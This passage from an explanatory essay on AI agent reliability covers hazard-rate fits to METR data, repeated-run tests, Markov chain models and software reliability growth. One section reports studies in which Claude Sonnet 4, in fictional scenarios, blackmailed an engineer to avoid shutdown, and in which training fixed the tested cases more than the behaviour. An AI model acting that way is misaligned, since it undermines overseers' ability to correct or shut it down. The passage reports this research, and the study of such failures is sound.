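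In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the shape parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1, which means the hazard falls during a task. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape parameter also barely changed as models improved (most were near 0.6), and nearly all of the progress came from the scale parameter.

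These differences sound technical, but they have large effects on any job that has to succeed nearly every time. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 h 35 min | 7 min | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 13 min | 25 s | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 1 h 25 min | 92 s | 25% |

The Weibull figure for 99% is $T_{99} = T_{50}\,(\ln 0.99/\ln 0.5)^{1/0.6}$, or 0.00086 of eight hours. An agent that can do a full day's work half of the time might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half a minute. For the 99% horizon to reach eight hours, the 50% horizon has to double about six times if the hazard is constant and about ten times if the shape is 0.6. At one doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives, six doublings would take two years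 and ten would take nearly three and a half.

The log-logistic row uses a slope of 0.8 for illustration. A slope of 1.1 would give a 99% horizon of more than seven minutes, which is longer than a constant hazard gives. Ord notes that in Hamilton's actual fits, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve did, although the two fitted the data about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but considers all 99% horizons very uncertain.

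METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. If one task in fifty had a faulty scorer, no agent could reach 99%.

Human minutes are also a problematic unit of exposure. Nguyen and Fithian modeled difficulty for AI as a function of human time that could take any shape as long as it never fell. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty hardly rises with human time, a Weibull curve fitted to minutes will tend to show a lower hazard per minute, even if nothing about the agent changes during a run.

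### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The more serious objection is that success can fall in exactly this way even if the risk stays constant within every task. In 1963 Frank Proschan studied air-conditioning systems in a fleet of Boeing airliners and found that, across the fleet, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. On any one aircraft the failure rate was roughly constant, but the rates differed between aircraft. Systems with high rates failed early, so those still running after a long time were mostly the ones with low rates. Proschan proved that a mix of systems with different constant failure rates always has a falling failure rate overall.

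The same can happen with agents. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tasks are easy, with a constant 2% risk of failure per hour of human working time, and the other 500 are hard, with a constant 50% risk.

| Hour | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Failures in this hour | Hazard overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 260 | 26% |
| 2 | 490 | 250 | 135 | 18% |
| 3 | 480 | 125 | 72 | 12% |
| 4 | 471 | 63 | 41 | 8% |
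| 8 | 434 | 4 | 11 | 2% |

By the eighth hour, the overall hazard is less than a tenth of what it was at the start, only because the agent has already failed nearly all of the hard tasks. METR's tasks each have a single length, so nobody tracks one group of tasks hour by hour like this. But if half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard, the success rates are the same as for the single group, at 74% on one-hour tasks, 49% on four-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

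The difference matters to an operator deciding whether to split up a long job, but not to an analyst who only wants to predict success on similar tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job, and the operator divides it into eight one-hour runs, all of which must succeed. If the hazard really falls during a run, with a shape of 0.6, each new run starts again in the risky early phase, and the chance of completing all eight drops to 20%. If the hazard is constant, the chance stays at 50%. If the hazard rises during a run, with a shape of 2, splitting the job raises the chance to 92%.

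Ord mentioned mixtures in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao works out how much they can obscure the way risk changes within a task. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant hazards, as long as the hazards differ between tasks in the right way. Zhao also considers a more general model in which each task has its own multiplier on the hazard, but all tasks share a Weibull shape $w$ that describes how risk changes during the task. In this model, a fitted shape of $\kappa$ implies only that $w$ is at least $\kappa$, so Hamilton's 0.6 is compatible with a risk that falls during a task, stays constant, or rises steeply. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, below the usual value for agents.

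For a log-logistic curve, the slope is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so its slope is below 1. By this check, its horizon curve can't show whether the risk rises or falls during a task.

### Why repeated runs help

Running each task twice is enough to tell an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks from one that has a 50% chance on each. The first agent succeeds both times on half of the tasks, while the second does so on about a quarter.

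Researchers write pass^k for the chance that $k$ runs at the same task all succeed. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, pass^k would be the single-run success rate to the power $k$, but it's usually much higher. Bjarnason's coding agent succeeded on 34.4% of attempts, so it would have solved 0.5% of its tasks five times out of five under those assumptions. It actually did so on 15.5%. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

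Zhao uses this agreement between runs to recover what the horizon curve hides. For two runs to succeed, the agent has to survive the task's accumulated risk twice over. At a constant hazard, this is exactly as hard as one run at a task of the same difficulty that is twice as long. If the hazard rises along the way, a smaller increase in length already doubles the risk, and if it falls, a larger one is needed. In Zhao's model the relation is

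$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S\!\left(2^{1/w}\,t\right),$$

and it holds whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length and the runs are independent.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, two runs will both succeed half of the time on tasks of 4 hours with a constant hazard, 2.5 hours with a within-task shape of 0.6, and 5.7 hours with a shape of 2. Zhao cites a paper by Merlet Echavarría that made this kind of comparison for four runs on METR's data. The 50% horizon for all four succeeding was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so in this model the result implies a shape of about 1.6 and a risk that rises during a task.

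The conclusion could be wrong if something other than the task makes runs succeed or fail together. For example, if METR launched several runs at once and a broken server ruined them all, their shared failure would look like evidence of a rising hazard.

### The same steps in a longer task

Even with repeated runs, interpreting the result as a change in risk during a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard for the agent as that hour would be if it were the whole task. METR's data contain no task at two lengths, so they can't be used to test this assumption directly. Zhao proves that they allow hardly any indirect test either. As long as success rates fall with task length for each agent and task, someone who sees only the final results can always construct a model that satisfies the assumption and produces exactly those results.

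Testing the assumption requires checking the steps within a run. Zhao gave models chains of simple arithmetic in which every step had a checkable answer. The prompt contained a starting value and two lists of numbers, and at each step the model had to multiply the previous value by a number from one list and add a number from the other. A 24-step task consisted of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length.

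In the opening experiment, on the open model Qwen3-8B, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there. When the task went on to step 48, only 573 of 800 got the same 24 steps right. The shorter version did better on 65 of the 100 chains, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. The other three experiments gave the same result:

| Experiment | Model | Steps in the short and long task | Loss on the shared steps, in percentage points |
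|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 |
| Replication, at two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 |
| Search for causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

In the replication, most of the errors came late in the task when Qwen3-8B ran at its developers' recommended sampling settings. The error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

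To find the cause, Zhao then varied the length of the lists and the number of values requested separately. When asked for 24 values, Qwen3-8B did 11.5 points worse with lists of 48 numbers than with lists of 24. Asking it for more values made little further difference. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually expect trouble. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also seemed to hurt. It isn't clear whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or went wrong because they also wrote more.

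The experiments also gave direct evidence that risk rises within a run. If the average hazard didn't rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square. The same check on gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps found a gap of 13 points. This comparison uses only runs of one length, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption, but it shows a rise for only some of the chains. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. Splitting a job may therefore help if someone can verify the intermediate result.

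These are two small open models doing arithmetic without tools, and a frontier agent that moves a shop's accounts may behave quite differently. But a longer job often also comes with a longer brief and more files, so it is risky to assume its early steps are as easy as those of a short job.

### METR's data again

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two sets of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no confidence interval indicated a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a falling hazard, which doesn't show that there is none.

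The strongest models, with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, showed signs of a rising hazard. To guard against shared breakdowns, Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the older data, all five of the strongest models had intervals on the side of a rising hazard. In the newer data, three out of five did. But the newer result depends on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data showed a clear rise.

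An anonymous paper under review independently reached much the same conclusion using a different statistical method. Both analyses support a claim about risk within a task only if the prefix assumption holds. If it doesn't, the results could equally mean that long tasks are disproportionately difficult from the start. Zhao's arithmetic experiments make this alternative more plausible, because the kind of violation found in them would bias the estimate towards a rising hazard.

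The simple curve in the second prediction therefore holds up only partly. METR's curves describe reasonably well how success falls across tasks near an agent's 50% horizon. They don't determine the 99% horizon, and they aren't evidence that an agent becomes safer as a run goes on. Operators will have to test an agent on week-long jobs to learn how it does on them.

### Counting failures step by step

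A researcher who can see an agent's steps can measure the hazard directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) did this for 84,540 runs of a version of the marshmallow test, which offers a child one sweet now or two for waiting. At each of 20 steps, a model chose between waiting and taking the smaller reward. About 6% of the runs ended at the first step. At each later step, an average of less than 1% of the remaining runs ended.

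The hazard falls sharply within these runs, but the data have the same pooling problem as Proschan's fleet. The runs came from eight models under 64 sets of instructions, some of which told the model to be a child or to crave marshmallows. The impatient combinations would drop out early and leave the patient ones, so the pooled hazard would fall even if no model's risk changed. Taking a marshmallow early is also very different from making a mistake at step 40 of a software migration.

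*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes a fuller model of what happens between the first step and the last. Its program, TraceToChain, sorts the steps in an agent's traces (records of its steps) into a few states, such as "planning" or "reading a tool's result", and counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. This produces an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which a run moves between states at random until it ends in success or failure. Engineers have used such chains for ordinary software for decades.

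A refund agent with two states shows how it works. From "searching", it goes on to "paying" 60% of the time, searches again 30% of the time and fails 10% of the time. From "paying", it succeeds 80% of the time, returns to searching 15% of the time and fails 5% of the time. If $a$ is the chance of eventual success from searching and $b$ the chance from paying, then

$$a = 0.3a + 0.6b, \qquad b = 0.8 + 0.15a,$$

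and $a$ comes to 79%. The agent has a 48% chance of success within two steps and 62% within three. The chain can also predict the effect of a repair. If a better search tool halved the failures while searching, so that 65% of those steps led on to paying, overall success would rise to 86%. With larger chains the method is the same. If the matrix $Q$ holds the chances of moving between unfinished states and the vector $R$ holds the chances of going straight to success, the chances of eventual success are $(I - Q)^{-1}R$. When failures are rare, the model reduces to the Goel–Okumoto model, a standard description of how software failures accumulate during debugging.

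In such a chain, the risk at each step depends only on the agent's current state. A run searching for the fortieth time has the same 10% risk as one searching for the first time. Tran-Truong and Le know that real agents may not fit this assumption, so TraceToChain tests whether earlier steps matter and whether the predicted time to success matches the traces. The assumption can't hold for the chains of sums in Zhao's experiments unless the state includes the task's length or the number of steps so far.

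A single chain fitted to all tasks treats them as equally hard, so its predicted pass^k differs from the actual pass^k in the same way as for Bjarnason's coding agent. Zhao notes that Tran-Truong and Le treat such a gap as a sign of hidden differences between tasks. That is sensible, but an operator would then need separate chains for easy and hard tasks.

The evidence that TraceToChain works is still limited. Tran-Truong and Le fitted chains to half of the traces from seven controlled, simulated set-ups and used them to predict the other half. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. They have not yet tested the method on real traces from the benchmarks SWE-bench (software repairs) and τ-bench (customer service). A harder test would be to fit a chain to short runs and use it to predict long ones. If agents resemble the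 models in Zhao's experiments, those predictions will be too optimistic.

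## Do agents become more reliable as their failures are found and fixed?

The third prediction is that agent services will fail less often as their operators find and fix faults. Ordinary programs usually improve this way, and since the early 1970s engineers have fitted curves to the improvement to forecast how many failures are still to come. Whether such forecasts could work for agents depends on whether the assumptions behind the curves, about how software is repaired and used, hold for agents too.

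### Three growth curves

In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda imagined a program with a fixed but unknown number of faults, $N$, each of which causes failures at the same rate $\phi$. The developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, so after $i$ repairs the failure intensity is

$$\lambda_i = \phi\,(N - i).$$

If a program has 100 faults and each causes a failure once every 50 weeks on average, the program starts with an average of 2 failures a week, and each repair lowers that rate by 0.02 failures a week.

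Goel and Okumoto's model, from 1979, has the same average path but describes it as a smooth curve. The expected number of failures up to time $t$ is

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}),$$

where $a$ is the total number of failures the program will ever produce, on average, and $b$ is the rate at which each remaining fault shows up. The slope of the curve is the failure intensity, $\lambda(t) = ab\,e^{-bt}$. With $a = 100$ and $b = 0.02$ per week, the intensity is again 2 failures a week at the start. After 50 weeks it has dropped to $2e^{-1}$, or about 0.74, and users have met about 63 of the expected 100 failures.

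Both models treat all faults as equally troublesome, which Adams's IBM data contradict. Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic curve, from 1984, allows for this by making early repairs worth more than late ones. Each failure and its repair lower the intensity by a constant percentage, not a constant amount, which gives

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta t), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1 + \lambda_0\theta t}.$$

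Here $\lambda_0$ is the initial failure intensity and $\theta$ sets how much each repair reduces it. The total number of failures on this curve has no upper limit, so failures keep occurring, but less and less often.

Suppose $\lambda_0$ is also 2 per week and $\theta$ is 0.01355, so that the logarithmic curve gives the same 63 failures in the first 50 weeks. The two curves then forecast very different futures:

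| Week | Failures per week, Goel–Okumoto | Failures per week, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The failure rate would fall to one in ten weeks after about 150 weeks on the first curve and 700 on the second. Data from the first half-year would hardly help an analyst choose between the curves, because their total failure counts at week 25 differ by about one.

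All three models rest on the same assumptions. The code changes only through repairs. People go on using the program in the same way. Each repair removes its fault at once and adds no new one. And somebody notices every failure. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, explains that if usage is stable and repairs are immediate and perfect, the failure intensity can only fall, and falls ever more gently. A fault that causes failures at rate $\lambda_i$ has a chance of $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ of still being there after time $t$, so the intensity is

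$$\lambda(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

Almost any smoothly flattening curve can come from some mixture of faults. Theory alone therefore can't justify preferring one family of curves to another.

For the program with 1,000 faults in the proportions of Adams's table, this sum starts at 8.4 failures per year of use. It falls to 3.2 after ten years of use (totaled across all customers), to 1.0 after 100 years and to 0.2 after 1,000.

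### How well the curves predicted

Miller and Peter Keiller tested six growth curves on failure data from 20 real programs. They fitted each curve to data from the first 10% of a program's recorded running time, then the first 20%, and so on up to 90%, and each time predicted how many failures would occur in the rest.

For one program, the logarithmic curve predicted 111 further failures after 30% of the running time, and 107 occurred. For another, it predicted 20 after 40% of the time, and 3 occurred. Its predictions were off by an average of 65% of the true number, the smallest average error of the six curves. The Goel–Okumoto curve was off by 71%, but it tended to predict too few failures, and this measure favors low predictions. An underestimate can never be off by more than 100%, while an overestimate has no limit. Keiller and Miller also tried eight automatic ways of choosing the best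 curve for each program as the data came in. None did better than using the logarithmic curve throughout.

Their data support growth itself much better than they support the forecasts. In all 20 programs, the last tenth of the running time produced fewer failures than the first tenth, usually far fewer. (Researchers who study reliability growth may be more likely to keep data that show it, of course.)

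Keiller and Miller shortened two of the data sets because of major changes to the code. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an operator whose software changes mid-year still needs a forecast.

The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), part of a review of US defence systems, concludes that reliability growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. This is mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new defects, so the failure rate doesn't fall steadily, but also because people use the software in different ways. The Council preferred measures of the software and its development, such as how much of the code has recently changed.

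In *Good enough reliability models* (Shape of Code, 2024), Jones doubts that anyone has found a good general model of software reliability, and says there is too little data to tell whether any proposed model predicts consistently better than the others. A 1987 textbook discussed 18 models, and researchers still publish new variants, fitted to a few tiny data sets. Nearly all the data come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

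### Replacing the model

A repair to an agent's scaffold, such as the rule that blocks refunds when the email addresses don't match, will still be in place next year, but the provider may have replaced the language model by then. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites research in which a new model version, or just new settings, broke behaviour that had been stable.

Suppose that in the Goel–Okumoto example, 60 of the 100 expected failures come from the scaffold and 40 from the language model. After 50 weeks of repairs, the scaffold causes 0.44 failures a week and the model 0.29. The provider then replaces the model with one that has 20 expected failures, half as many as the old one had at the start. If none of the earlier repairs help with the new model's mistakes, it starts out causing 0.40 failures a week, and the service becomes less reliable. To avoid that, the new model would need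 to have no more than about 15 expected failures.

Some repairs will carry over to a new model, like the rule about email addresses. Others may do harm because they compensate for a tendency the new model doesn't have. An operator who wants to keep using growth curves would have to restart the count of failures caused by the model with every replacement.

The software around the model can also get worse, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that lowered the quality of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic made each change to solve a problem:

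| Date (2026) | Change | Problem it addressed | Result | Days until fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default | Waits so long that the program seemed frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent | 34 |
| 26 March | Deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour | Slow, costly restarts | A bug deleted it at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful | 15 |
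| 16 April | An instruction to keep answers short | A wordy new model | Coding quality fell | 4 |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The drop affected both Opus 4.7, the wordy model for which Anthropic had written the instruction, and the older Opus 4.6.

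Three attempted improvements made the service worse within seven weeks. None of the growth curves allows for this, since they can only fall. The failures were also harder to count than crashes, because each change affected different users at different times and Anthropic at first could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt and plans to release risky changes more gradually. When it later gave its models the faulty code and the related code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore help developers repair scaffolds, even though switching to them brings new failures.

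### Changing use

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that the tasks people give a language model vary over time as well as between users. Its definition of reliability, taken from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), assumes that all tasks come independently from one operational profile, a condition that is hard to meet over a year.

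The work given to agents may be especially likely to get harder over time, because people who see an agent handle small jobs well have good reason to give it bigger ones. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and one task in ten is hard. It then fails on 2.9% of tasks overall. A year later, repairs have halved both failure rates, but three tasks in ten are now hard, so the overall rate has risen to 3.35%.

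METR's curve for success by task length has the same consequence. As long as the slope stays the same, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's time horizon. If the horizon doubles and users respond by setting tasks twice as long, the same share of tasks will fail as before. To tell whether the agent has improved, an operator can count failures separately for each kind of task or rerun a fixed set of old tasks.

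Failures can also become harder to notice. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) compared user-reported problems across successive versions of open-source language models. In later versions, crashes made up a smaller share of the reports and subtle output errors made up a larger share. This could be ordinary reliability growth, in which the obvious faults are fixed first. But people report crashes far more readily than slightly wrong answers, so reports may fall faster than failures.

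### Does training remove the fault or only the tested cases?

Developers who retrain a model to fix failures can't predict how widely its behaviour will change. Retraining might change behaviour far beyond those failures, or it might fix them only on inputs that closely resemble the training examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model against a failure can reduce it a little or a lot, depending on the training data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data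 it fell to about 1%.

Training on scenarios very similar to the test appeared to fix the failure on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It still misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on these scenarios.

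A growth curve fitted to the test results would show failures falling from 22 per 100 runs to one, while users could still encounter failures at nearly the old rate. The repair also makes the test less useful, because the test no longer detects the remaining problem. Software testers would have a similar problem if a programmer made the program return the right answer for each test case without fixing the faulty calculation.

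Another set of training examples improved the test result as much as the largest set of scenarios had, with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, without using tools or facing any temptation itself. The resulting model also did best in an older version of the automated audit. But when Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step in preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

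Anthropic's later experience has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training fixes for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent tried to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have steered it away from narrow solutions. These were the best of many attempts, though, so a typical fix may carry over less well.

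The same fix can also have different effects on different models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A provider that has repaired one model therefore can't assume the same training examples will repair its successor.

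Retraining can fix failures beyond the tested cases, but only tests that the developers didn't train against can show whether it has. Most of this evidence concerns deliberate misconduct such as deception and blackmail. Ordinary mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer, may be easier or harder to train away.

### Reliability from one model to the next

Even if each new model brings new faults, providers could be getting better at building reliable models. Rabanser and colleagues looked for such a trend in their 15 models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used twelve metrics, which they grouped under four headings:

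| Heading | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | How well the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
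| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require searching the web and working with files. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions five ways, changed the data formats and, in some runs, made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

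Accuracy, the share of tasks solved, rose substantially over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved most. Consistency remained low, and on GAIA recent models were no better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

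In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* showed overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet include the models that replaced these two in the second half of 2026.

The tracker's "reliability" is different from the probability of running without failure. It is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and safety has its own score so that the average can't hide rare disasters. For a task that an agent solves in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, the score for consistent outcomes is

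$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 for consistent outcomes, while one that fails all five scores 1. This is why the least accurate agent on the tracker scores higher on this measure than ten of the other fourteen. About three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents comes from predictability.

Accuracy is the better measure for the older question of how often a system fails. The least accurate agent failed on 83% of tasks and the most accurate on 20%, which is a large improvement. But the providers built new models instead of repairing one system fault by fault, so this isn't the kind of reliability growth the three curves describe. Rabanser and colleagues' results concern the remaining failures, which are now fewer but not much easier to anticipate.

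The measurements also needed correcting. An early formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so the first published scores were too low. The agents could also find GAIA's answers in an accessible file or on websites that hosted copies, and some file names revealed which benchmark they were taking. The Princeton team corrected the formula, fixed the leaks and found the same general trend. The study used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so its results may not hold for agents in general.

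In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. They don't expect the reliability score to keep rising in a straight line, which would bring it to 100% in about three years. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, and that agents working alone on important tasks need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

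Applied to failure rates, their expectation matches the Goel–Okumoto curve, on which every tenfold reduction takes the same time, a little over two years in the earlier example. On the logarithmic curve, the first tenfold reduction takes more than six years and the second more than sixty. Adams's mix of faults would take longer to remove than either curve suggests, because each tenfold increase in use, from 10 to 100 years or from 100 to 1,000, cut the failure rate only three- to fivefold. If the faults in agents vary as much in how often they cause failures as those in IBM's products did, operators can expect quick progress at first and then a very long wait for the last few nines of reliability.

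## How much trouble-free operation shows that an agent is reliable?

An operator who waits for those last few nines of reliability also needs a way to tell when the agent has reached them. A refund agent that gets its first 300 requests right may be excellent, or it may have been lucky. An agent that fails on average once in 200 requests still has a 22% chance of getting the first 300 right.

### The rule of three

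Suppose an agent fails on each request with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of handling $n$ requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent handles $n$ requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean requests, the bound is about 1%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would complete all 300 without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ if one request fails and $6.3/n$ if two fail.

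The rule puts a limit on the failure rate, but operators often want to know how long a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for someone who starts out knowing almost nothing. They assume a constant failure rate $\lambda$ and treat every value of it as equally likely beforehand. The chance of $t_0$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so by Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence) the belief about $\lambda$ after a clean test has the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over that belief gives

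$$P(\text{no failure for another } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the operator would need 99,000 failure-free hours. The same starting belief also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$, so the two results agree.

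Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic" to assume beforehand that all failure rates are equally likely. They therefore also asked what prior belief would justify giving a system an even chance of running a million hours without failure after it had run 1,000. One such belief already gives the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test raises that chance by four percentage points. In their other example, the chance starts at 49.9%.

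### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, applied similar arithmetic to aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Even with 10,000 copies, a test with reasonable protection against both wrongly passing and wrongly rejecting the system would take 342 years.

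Reliability growth curves, which track how the failure rate falls as bugs are fixed, don't help much. In one of Nagel and Skrivan's programs, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in real use and the testers ran it a thousand times faster. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

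Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options for engineers: accept less demanding requirements or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for an earlier reactor. Testing had become much easier because fast computers can simulate enormous numbers of cases, but after a billion simulated tests, the main worry is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is right.

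They also explained that how much reliability anyone can credibly claim for software depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. A small protection program is much easier to assess than an air traffic system. Other researchers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim about software is credible.

### What prior evidence can add

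Most engineers know something about a system before they see it run. They may know that its design is simple, that its predecessors worked well, or that someone has proved parts of it correct. How much should this knowledge raise their confidence that the system is reliable?

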